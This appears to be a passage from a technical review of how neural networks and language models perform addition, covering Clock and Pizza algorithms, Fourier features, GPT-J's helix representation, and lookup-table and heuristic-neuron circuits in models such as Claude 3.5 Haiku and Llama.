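The cosines and sines of $c$ are constants for each answer token, so the unembedding matrix can hold them and compute the score as a weighted sum. If all four circles count equally, 95 scores 4, while 94 and 96 score only 1.12. On the period-100 circle alone, 95 would score 1 and 96 would score 0.998, and a little noise could reverse their order. The small circles therefore separate neighbouring numbers, but they can't separate 95 from 85 or 105, which have the next-highest score, 3.81. Each of the four circles places 95 and 195 at the same point, so a model that adds numbers up to 99 also needs the linear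 component, or a circle with a longer period, to distinguish them.

### Small networks trained on modular addition

Researchers first found this algorithm in networks trained only to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113, so 100+20 gives 7. Circles suit this task because the numbers wrap around from 112 back to 0.

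The network trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It soon memorised them, but its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network had learned. Its starting vectors placed the numbers on circles at five main frequencies. The numbers went around these circles 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as they ran through all 113 values. The attention and MLP layers produced the cosine and sine of the summed angle, and the output matrix scored each answer as in the formula above. None of the circles had a period of 10, which is expected because the task doesn't involve decimal digits.

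Several tests supported this reading. The output matrix used ten quantities from the MLP, two for each frequency, and a cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93 to 98% of the variance in each. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the error measure by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of one frequency, did not change accuracy.

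*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that even in this tiny network, Nanda and colleagues left one step unexplained. They showed that the MLP's output had the form the algorithm requires, but not how the neurons produced it.

### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the Clock algorithm and found that very similar networks can learn a different one. They trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the Clock algorithm. A version with all its attention weights fixed at the same value, so that attention could no longer help multiply the inputs, learned what they call the Pizza algorithm.

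The Pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. With $w = 2\pi/T$, the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint's direction gives half the summed angle, up to a half turn, so the network still has to double it. It can use absolute values for this, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Neurons that set negative inputs to zero can easily compute absolute values, and the network doesn't have to multiply two inputs together. On the period-10 circle of the running example, the midpoint of 216° and 324° lies at 270°. Doubling gives 540°, or 180° after subtracting a full turn, which again means a last digit of 5.

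The Pizza method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The length of the midpoint vector depends on $a-b$, and if the two numbers lie opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. In 36+51, the angles are 216° and 36°, so the period-10 circle would give no information about the last digit. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%.

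This weakness also offers a way to tell the two algorithms apart. The Pizza's scores follow

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

whereas the Clock's scores lack the first factor. For single circles of the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

When the researchers varied how much of the normal attention a network kept, they found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms, though some networks may combine them. Many other networks learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer networks in the main experiments, and 6 to 12% of networks with two to four layers, placed numbers on clean circles. Some arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock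 and Pizza networks both carry out the same, more abstract procedure, which combines partial information about several remainders. Even so, these small networks learn such varied solutions that it is risky to assume a language model with dozens of layers uses the Clock.

### Fourier features in pretrained models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that GPT-2 XL uses circles even for ordinary sums, where the reason to use them is less obvious because the sums do not wrap around. They first trained the model further on addition problems phrased in words ("Put together 15 and 93"), with numbers up to 260, after which it solved 99.74% of new problems. They then applied the logit lens to the output of each attention and MLP step to see which answers each one made more likely.

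For 15+93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers in general, while other steps favoured numbers close to the answer, 108. These patterns of scores can be decomposed into waves of different periods. Waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out in both attention and MLP outputs, while strong waves with long periods appeared only in the MLPs. A long-period wave raises the scores of all numbers near the answer, and a short-period wave favours those with the right remainder when divided by its period.

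Zhou and colleagues tested how much each kind of wave matters by filtering it out of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs or both. Short waves here have periods of about 10 or less. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Outputs filtered | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

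Without long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6. These errors fit Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention mainly determines its remainders.

This division is only approximate. Removing short waves from both kinds of output did far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the MLPs supply some of the same information. The filter also identifies which components supply a piece of information, but other components may have computed it. For example, an attention head at the last position can pass on a last digit that earlier MLPs computed at that position. Kantamneni and Tegmark later found heads in GPT-J that seem to do this. The result is therefore compatible with the evidence that MLPs do the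 adding.

### Why pretrained models have these circles

The circles in GPT-2 XL came from its original training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights on addition alone, it developed no Fourier features and reached 94.44% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2, trained the same way, reached only 53.95%. When they gave the smaller GPT-2 the pretrained model's number vectors, kept those fixed and trained the rest from scratch, it reached 100% with each of five random starting points, so the vectors evidently contained what it had failed to learn by itself.

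A peak in a wave analysis isn't enough to show that a model has this information. *Convergent Evolution* found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, had a stronger period-10 peak than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet linear probes predicted the last digit no better than chance from the LSTM's number vectors, while they scored 85 out of 100 with the transformer's. A peak means that the average vector for numbers ending in 6 differs from the average for numbers ending in 7, but the individual vectors can still vary so much that the groups overlap. Zhou and colleagues' ablations are therefore better evidence than the peaks.

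The same work varied the training text to see what makes the last digit readable. Swapping numbers between passages, which breaks the link between numbers and their context, lowered the score from 85 to 29. Allowing only one number in each training sequence lowered it to 45. Transformers can therefore learn the last digit partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. They can also learn it from addition, since networks trained from scratch on sums of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, had nearly perfect scores for periods 2, 5 and 10. Networks trained on sums in which every number was a single token did not, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' failure to find Fourier features in such a model. When the sums were in base 15, the readable periods became 3, 5 and 15, so networks trained on sums take their periods from how the numbers are written.

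Other models mostly follow the pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) tested six models from three families on numbers in ordinary sentences and found that probes based on sines and cosines were consistently among the best at recovering the number. But *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that the number vectors of OLMo 2 32B do not follow the pattern.

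### The helix in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models that had no extra training on addition. They tested all 10,000 additions of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answers 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Each model encodes every number and answer as a single token. Most of the detailed work is on GPT-J, because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's.

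The researchers first examined GPT-J's states for the numbers 0 to 360 after the first layer. A Fourier analysis showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers 0 to 99, position along the direction in which the states varied most changed almost linearly with the number. The researchers chose 100 as the fourth period, partly because its wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The choice of periods is somewhat sensitive to which numbers are included. The period-2 peak disappeared when they included one more number, 361 instead of 360, but their later tests supported keeping period 2.

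The researchers used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix. They replaced the state at the first number, once with the real state from another run and once with the helix's approximation of that state. If the helix's nine values preserve what the model uses, the approximation should raise the correct answer's score almost as much as the real state does.

They compared the helix with three other approximations. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the nine directions along which the states vary most, regardless of what those directions represent. The others were the circles without the linear component and a polynomial with nine terms. In GPT-J, the real state raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 at the most effective layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, the circles alone by 6.83, PCA by 6.13 and the polynomial by 3.09. The circles therefore account for most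 of the helix's effect, and the linear component adds a little. At the first number's position, the helix also did better than the alternatives in Pythia and Llama for most choices of how many circles to include.

Two checks make it unlikely that the helix fits just because it is flexible. It still outperformed PCA when fitted to 80% of the numbers and tested on the other 20%, and a helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no useful effect. Deleting the helix's directions from the state damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole state, so addition in GPT-J also depends on those directions. The helix patch had a smaller effect than copying the whole state, which makes it less likely that the patch worked through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

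The results are weaker for other tasks. The table gives the largest increase in the correct answer's score at any layer of GPT-J.

| Task | Whole state | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

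The helix did worse than PCA on division, multiplication and solving x − a = 0. In the last task, the model only has to repeat $a$ from the prompt, yet the helix recovered about two thirds of the whole state's effect, compared with 86% for addition. GPT-J's state therefore contains other information about which number it has read, possibly tied to the token itself. On the remainder task, the helix had a slightly larger effect than the real state. By the standard of Tanyel and Ayvaz, that would be a reason for caution, though all the effects on this task were small. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the helix explains how GPT-J represents numbers for addition and that other tasks may use additional structure.

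### From two helices to one

For the addition itself, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, whose 28 layers they number from 0 to 27, works in four steps:

1. At their own positions, GPT-J represents $a$ and $b$ as helices.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build the helix for $a+b$.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few late attention heads, turn this helix into scores for the answer tokens.

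Patching 20 of the model's 448 attention heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Of these 20, 11 mainly moved the helices of the two numbers to the last position. Another 5, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, attended to the last position and passed the helix of the sum on to the output. The remaining 4 did some of both. Layers 24 to 26 overlap with the band in which Stolfo and colleagues found the transfer in GPT-J.

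Eleven of the MLPs were enough for 95% of the total effect. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix for $a+b$ fit the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect on the answer passed through later components. At layer 19 the fit got worse, and the MLPs began to affect the answer's score more directly. This change suggests that the earlier MLPs compute the sum and the later ones translate it into a token.

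The residual stream at the last position provides similar evidence. At some layers of GPT-J, a nine-value helix for $a+b$ preserved more of the information needed for the answer than 27 PCA directions did. This helix also worked for Pythia, but less well for Llama, the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

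They also looked at individual neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) were enough to solve 80% of the problems, with all the others held at their average values. For each of these neurons they modelled the weighted sum it computes before applying its nonlinear function:

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[c_t\,t + \sum_{T} c_{T,t}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\right)\right],$$

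where $T$ again takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $c$ and $d$ are constants fitted separately for each neuron. Putting these modelled values into the network in place of the real ones kept about 75% of the accuracy. In layers 14 to 18, the neurons' inputs depended mostly on $a$ and $b$ separately, and from layer 19 onwards mostly on $a+b$. This agrees with what the MLP outputs suggested.

### Why circles might beat a line

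The helix contains a linear component, so in principle a model could add numbers by adding lengths along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this in GPT-J by fitting a line to its states for the numbers 0 to 99 after the first layer. The line fit very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 (1 would be perfect). They then added the positions of two numbers on the line and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, whereas GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

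The reason is that small circles separate neighboring numbers more widely than a line does. On a line from 0 to 99, an error of half a unit is enough to turn 95 into 96, but on the period-10 circle those two numbers are 36° apart. The large circle or the line only has to get close to the answer, and the small circles can then select the exact number. The model that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch fits this explanation, since it lacked the short waves and often missed by one. Kantamneni and Tegmark call their test preliminary. It used one line at one early layer, so a more precise linear code could exist elsewhere in the network.

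GPT-J's mistakes also look like those of a system that uses circles. Among its wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7% were too low by 10 and 27.9% were too high by 10. The scoring formula could explain both errors, because numbers that differ from the answer by 10 match it on all the small circles. GPT-J also tends to give lower scores to larger numbers, which would explain why its answers are more often too low than too high. Forgotten carries explain the low answers less well, because a carry is only needed when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and these errors were not more common in those cases.

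Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models. They took an answer that was off by a multiple of 10 as a sign of Fourier features. Such errors made up 93% of the mistakes by GPT-J, 73% of those by Phi-2 (a small Microsoft model), 87% of those by PaLM-2, and all of those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They could study only the answers of PaLM-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this is weak evidence about the mechanism. Any method that works out the last digit separately from the rough size of the answer would tend to make the same mistakes.

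### The multiplication step

The helix fit for $a+b$ at the last position shows how the model stores the sum, but not how the model computes it. A model that looked up 95 in a table and then stored it in its usual number format would also produce a helix for 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore go further than the result allows when they take the helix as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm.

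The neuron analysis is stronger evidence for the Clock, since it shows that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 receive periodic information about both numbers. But a neuron that detects "the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9" would need the same input. The Clock's distinguishing step is multiplying cosines and sines, and Kantamneni and Tegmark write that they could not isolate this step in the model. They treat the model's use of trigonometric identities as a hypothesis and say that the Clock may be only one of several methods working together.

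An ordinary MLP could do the multiplication in principle. The identity $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$ turns a product into a difference of squares, and neurons that set negative inputs to zero can approximate a square with a few straight segments. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) uses this method to construct a network that computes the cosine and sine of a summed angle. The Pizza algorithm gets a similar result from absolute values. GPT-J may use a different method.

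Llama's MLPs are gated, which makes multiplication easier. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, applies a nonlinear function to one and multiplies the result by the other. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used this design to examine the summing step in Llama-3.1-8B more closely than earlier work had. They searched for directions in the residual stream that they could patch to change either an input or the answer. At the last position, the answer became available right after the MLP in layer 18, shortly after the layers where Mamidanna and colleagues found the transfer in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

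Feucht and colleagues then found the 28 neurons in that MLP, about 0.2% of the layer, that write most strongly to the answer's directions. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced accuracy only to 86%, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers, which may depend on further neurons with long periods. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle with its own period, and its neurons' contributions add up to a vector that points to the sum's angle.

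The model also uses these neurons for questions about hours, weekdays and months, where the multiplication is easier to see. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, each of the two weighted sums responds to a different input, so the neuron multiplies information about the two inputs, as the identities require. But for plain sums such as 36+59, both weighted sums respond to both numbers in all 28 neurons. Patching one input just before this MLP worked only about 60% of the time for plain sums, compared with more than 95% for the other questions, so the model may have begun to combine the numbers before this MLP.

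Two of the neurons have a period of 2 and distinguish odd sums from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues removed just these two during questions about months, the model shifted probability from the right month to its neighbours. This supports the idea that small circles sharpen a rough answer. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, gives the same explanation but says that the need for several periods is still something of an open question.

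Feucht and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by moving its state to different points on the circles. This worked only when they made the circles ten times larger than normal, so it does not show that circles of normal size determine the answer by themselves. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The ablations are better evidence that Llama needs these neurons, but they do not show that the neurons perform an exact rotation. A group of neurons that each recognise a few combinations of digits could also produce a vector pointing to the right angle.

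## Lookup tables and rough estimates

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to add small numbers with a partly memorised addition table. For 36+59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another group contains a memorised entry for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a last digit of 5. Together, these results determine the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

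Ameisen and colleagues traced this circuit as a test case for attribution graphs, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied it further in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". Haiku doesn't need the word "calc", but it helps the smaller, 18-layer research model that they also examined. On prompts of this form with numbers up to 99, Haiku's top answer was right every time, and the smaller model's was right 98.6% of the time. The smaller model has the same families of features, but they are less precise.

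### Operand plots

Researchers usually label a feature by reading passages of text that activate it, which can mislead them. Addition allows a better method because there are only 10,000 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on every pair and recorded how active each feature was at the = sign. They drew the results for each feature as a square grid, called an operand plot, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Within this range, the plot completely describes what the feature responds to.

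The shape of a feature's plot on the grid shows what kind of feature it is. An add-function feature, such as "add something near 57", depends on only one of the numbers, so its plot has stripes parallel to one side. A lookup-table feature depends on a condition for each number. The one for final digits 6 and 9 produces a regular grid of separate points, while one for "near 36 plus near 60" produces a single patch. A sum feature depends only on the total, which is constant along a diagonal, so "the sum is near 92" appears as one broad diagonal band and "the sum ends in 5" as thin diagonals ten steps apart.

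The researchers used these plots to correct some of their labels. From passages of text alone, they had labeled the lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow its activations. A true "ends in 5" feature would also respond to 31+64, but the lookup feature does not.

### The circuit for 36+59

The table shows the main features on the two pathways, in the order in which they influence each other.

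| Kind of feature | Last digit | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Input | ends in 6; ends in 9 | about 30; about 59 |
| Add-function | add something ending in 9 | add something near 57 |
| Lookup-table | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | near 36 plus near 60 |
| Sum | ends in 5 | near 92 |

The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision. The paths feed into features for sums ending in 95, and these features raise the score of the token 95.

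The last digit limits the answer to numbers such as 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest to the estimate of 92. The estimate can be off by almost 5 in either direction without changing the answer. This circuit has no feature that represents a carried 1. Instead, the estimate rules out 85, which is the answer someone would get by forgetting to carry the 1.

The lookup step may seem unnecessary, since a sum feature could in principle take its input straight from the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues show why this doesn't work. Each feature applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. If attention has brought the two numbers to the = sign separately, the weighted sum has the form

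$$p(a,b) = g(a) + h(b) + k,$$

where $g$ depends only on the first number, $h$ only on the second, and $k$ is a constant. It follows that

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4).$$

Suppose that a feature is active when $p$ is positive, and that it should detect sums equal to 5. Both terms on the left must then be positive, so at least one term on the right is positive too, and the feature will also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, whose sums are 4 and 6. A feature of this kind can detect a pair of conditions, but not an exact sum in one step. Later features can combine all the pairs that give the same result. In Haiku, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 and 9, for 7 and 8, and so on.

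The restriction doesn't apply to the gated neurons in Llama, which multiply two weighted sums. For whole numbers $a$ and $b$, the product $(a+b-4.5)(5.5-a-b)$ is positive only when $a+b=5$. A model with gated neurons may therefore need a separate lookup step less.

Ameisen and colleagues also looked beyond this prompt, at the fixed weights between all features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most of the connections made sense given the operand plots of the two features they linked. Almost none of the features represented the complete answer until the last few layers. Before that, the model had only partial results, some of which both raised the scores of matching answers directly and fed into more precise features.

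### Testing the circuit

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to test the circuit in Haiku itself. They set the activity of one group of features at a time to the negative of its original value. Setting it to zero often changes the output too little, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

Suppressing "ends in 6" or "ends in 9" weakened the later steps of the last-digit pathway but left "near 92" mostly unchanged. With "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku output 98 with high confidence, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. Suppressing the rough-size features at the inputs weakened the estimate and did not affect the last-digit pathway.

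The 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had used the last digit of 59 twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, from 6+6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into these digits. When they suppressed the lookup feature for 6 and 9, Haiku's probabilities spread over a range of about five numbers. When they suppressed the feature for sums ending in 95, the probabilities spread more widely.

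Some of these results were almost certain in advance, because the experiments hold attention fixed and insert a feature's altered output directly, which changes the next feature almost automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer. Those changes are good evidence that Haiku computes the last digit and the rough size separately, but weaker evidence for the exact table entries, since the answer of 91 did not fit the simple prediction.

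### What the graph leaves out

Because attribution graphs hold attention fixed, this one doesn't explain why some heads attend to 36 and others to 59. This gap matters less for short sums, because most of the computation happens after attention has brought in the numbers. In other tasks, the main step is missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer, B, back to the letter B in the list of options, but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

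Part of the MLPs' computation is missing too. Even the largest set of features for Haiku left a reconstruction error of about 22%, which the graphs show as uninterpretable error nodes. The researchers also grouped similar features by hand and left out parts they considered uninteresting, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

This circuit is also one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

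### Haiku's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, then asked how it had got 95. Its explanation was the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers also drew a graph for the answer 95 in this conversation, and it had the same input, add-function, lookup and sum features as the graph for the shorter prompt. The question's wording had therefore not made Haiku switch to the school method.

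The explanation is partly right, because the circuit does use a memorised result for 6+9. The carry and the separate addition of the tens digits do not match the circuit.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests a reason. Haiku may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to add in a single forward pass without such guidance. Training text that explains a sum describes how a person would do it, so a model can predict that text well without reporting its own computation.

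The mismatch shows that a fluent, plausible explanation can be wrong about how a model reached its answer. It isn't evidence that Haiku was hiding its method, which would require some sign that the model could have described the real one. It also doesn't show that written working is useless, because Haiku gave this explanation after the answer, when the explanation could no longer affect the 95. If a model writes "6+9=15" before it answers, those tokens become part of its input and can change the result. The example is also only one question to one model, and the unexplained part of the graph could contain a weak carry mechanism.

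### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues described a similar mechanism a few months earlier in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), which studied individual neurons in open models. They propose that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers a little more likely. They tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four basic operations with numbers up to 300. Both Llama models solved 97% of the additions, but Pythia solved 30% and GPT-J 23%. The researchers looked for mechanisms only in problems that a model solved, so the results for Pythia and GPT-J concern a minority of the additions.

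Most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B. Linear probes could read the answer at the last position from layer 16 onwards, so the researchers searched the MLPs in the later layers, using activation patching on one neuron at a time. When they set all but the 200 most influential neurons in each of those layers (about 1.5% of the total) to their average values, the model kept most of its preference for the right answer. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

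The researchers then drew an operand plot for each of these neurons, the method that Ameisen and colleagues later adopted for features. Many of the plots had recognisable patterns, which they sorted into five types:

- **Range:** one of the numbers, or the answer, lies in a certain interval.
- **Modulo:** a number or the answer leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
- **Digit pattern:** a number or the answer has certain digits, such as a 5 in the tens place.
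- **Identical operands:** the two numbers are equal.
- **Multiple results:** the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers. This type applies only to division.

Some heuristic neurons respond to both numbers together and directly promote the answers that fit. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers. Neurons that respond to only one of the numbers often write information for later layers to use. These neurons can build on simpler patterns in the first layer's MLP, where one neuron responds to numbers ending in 8 and another to numbers above 100.

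To classify neurons automatically, the researchers compared two sets of problems. One set, $H$, contains every problem that fits a given heuristic. The other, $N$, contains the same number of problems, chosen because the neuron is most active on them. The score is the share of problems that the sets have in common:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|H \cap N|}{|H|}.$$

For heuristics that should promote an answer directly, the researchers first multiplied each neuron's activity by how strongly its output favours the right answer. A neuron matched a heuristic if it scored at least 0.6, and it could match several. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one heuristic.

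That figure is less conclusive than it seems, because the researchers defined the types after looking at the plots and chose the threshold by estimating false matches by hand. A label also describes only the problems on which a neuron is most active, so it leaves out how the neuron's activity varies over the rest.

The ablations are better evidence, because they test whether a neuron's label predicts what it does. In the first experiment, the researchers set all the neurons with one label to zero, then tested the model on 200 problems it had previously solved, 100 that fit the heuristic and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the problems that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on the others fell by less. The model still solved most of the problems that fit, partly because several other heuristics also support each answer. Some neurons also respond to only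 some of the problems that fit their label.

In the second experiment, the researchers took a single problem, listed the heuristics that should apply to it, and removed the neurons that best matched them. This did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose labels did not apply. The labels therefore predict, at least roughly, which neurons the model needs for a given problem.

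### How the heuristics form and why they fail

The developers of Pythia-6.9B published copies of the model from throughout its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could follow the heuristics as they formed. They compared the final model, after 143,000 training steps, with earlier copies going back to step 23,000, the first at which it did arithmetic reasonably well. The final model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually. On average, the heuristic neurons that remained in the final model accounted for 79% of what all the heuristics contributed at each earlier stage.

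At every stage, removing 25 heuristic neurons per layer that matched a problem brought accuracy close to zero. The results thus showed no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, though one could have existed before step 23,000. This gradual development differs from the delayed jump Nanda and colleagues saw in their small network for modular addition.

The researchers tested whether Llama3-8B makes mistakes because too few heuristics apply to a problem, by comparing 50 problems it solved with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons matched the failed problems than the solved ones. However, the failed problems had less total support for the right answer, calculated from how active each neuron was and how much its output favoured that answer. The difference was slight and the sample small, but it suggests that errors come from heuristics that respond too weakly or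 promote the right answer too little.

A later experiment supports this. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied problems that three small Llama models solved in one form, such as Python code, but failed in another, such as a word problem. They copied the activity of a shared set of heuristic neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the errors. The needed neurons were evidently present in the failed runs but had the wrong levels of activity. The experiment does not show why those levels were wrong, and the copied activity may already have contained the answer.

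### Does this conflict with rotation?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic using something between a general algorithm and memorised answers. They regard the Fourier features that Zhou and colleagues found as only part of this more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, conclude that models use the Clock algorithm. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models alone can't explain the difference.

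The two accounts conflict much less if they describe the same activity at different levels. Ameisen and colleagues take roughly this view and call the two lines of work complementary, since one starts from how a model stores numbers and the other from the steps it carries out. The lookup entry for 6 and 9 gives the same result as adding their angles on the period-10 circle. The rough-size pathway serves the same function as the period-100 circle and the linear component. Some of Haiku's important features also have operand plots similar to those of the GPT-J neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark described with waves.

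The methods make it hard to tell the accounts apart. Suppose a neuron's activity follows a smooth wave of period 10 that peaks at numbers ending in 6. The tenth of numbers on which it is most active are exactly those ending in 6, so it would get a perfect score as a detector of them, although it also responds strongly to numbers ending in 5 and 7. A neuron that doesn't follow a wave could also be mistaken for one that does, because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted 27 constants to each neuron, and a formula with so many constants can approximate many other patterns.

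Each method also favours a particular kind of result. Training a replacement model penalises having many features active at once, which encourages sharp, separate features like table entries. The formula for GPT-J's neurons consists of waves and straight lines, so any other kind of rule would show up only as a poor fit.

In a post about their work, Kantamneni and Tegmark call it likely that language models combine several algorithms, but they do not argue that the two accounts describe the same neurons. They also point out that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B have patterns unlike those in GPT-J. The heuristics results also differ between models, since removing the neurons that matched a problem had a larger effect in Llama3-70B than in GPT-J or Pythia. Evidence for heuristics is therefore strong in the Llama models, where Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence for the Clock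 is weakest. Models may differ in how much they use each method.

The 28 periodic neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B complicate this division. There are 100 possible pairs of last digits, so 28 neurons are too few to hold a separate entry for each pair. They could still act as a coarser table, with each neuron covering many pairs, but such a table would differ little from a set of waves.

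Other findings are harder to describe as rotations. Haiku has features that promote numbers starting with 9 or with 95, and one that promotes "simple" numbers, such as small numbers, multiples of 100, and 360. Ameisen and colleagues note that waves do not describe features like these. The features seem to reflect how people write and use numbers more than where the numbers fall on a circle. In GPT-J, the late neurons raise and lower the scores of answers at regular intervals, usually with the same period as their input, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found these patterns too complex for simple sines and cosines to describe well.

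Several obvious tests would not distinguish the two accounts. Under both, moving the stored 36 to the position of 37 would change the answer from 95 to 96, because a table would then use the entry for 7 and 9. Errors of exactly 10 are also consistent with both accounts.

Removing specific neurons is a more informative test of whether a model adds with a lookup table or by rotation. If the model uses separate table entries, removing the neurons for 6+9 should cause errors when adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, but leave 7+8 intact. If it adds by rotation, removing neurons from one circle should affect all pairs of digits and make the model confuse answers that this circle normally separates. There is evidence for both. When Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for a heuristic, accuracy fell more on problems that fit it, which is consistent with a lookup table. Feucht and colleagues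 found evidence of rotation when they removed two neurons with a period of 2 and the model confused neighbouring months.

A more direct test would measure what a whole layer of neurons writes to the period-10 circle for each of the 100 pairs of last digits. Exact rotation produces vectors of equal length that point to the correct angle for every pair. Under the Pizza algorithm, the length would depend on the difference between the two numbers. A table learned entry by entry need not follow either rule, so its vectors should vary irregularly from pair to pair.

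## Digits and carries in longer sums

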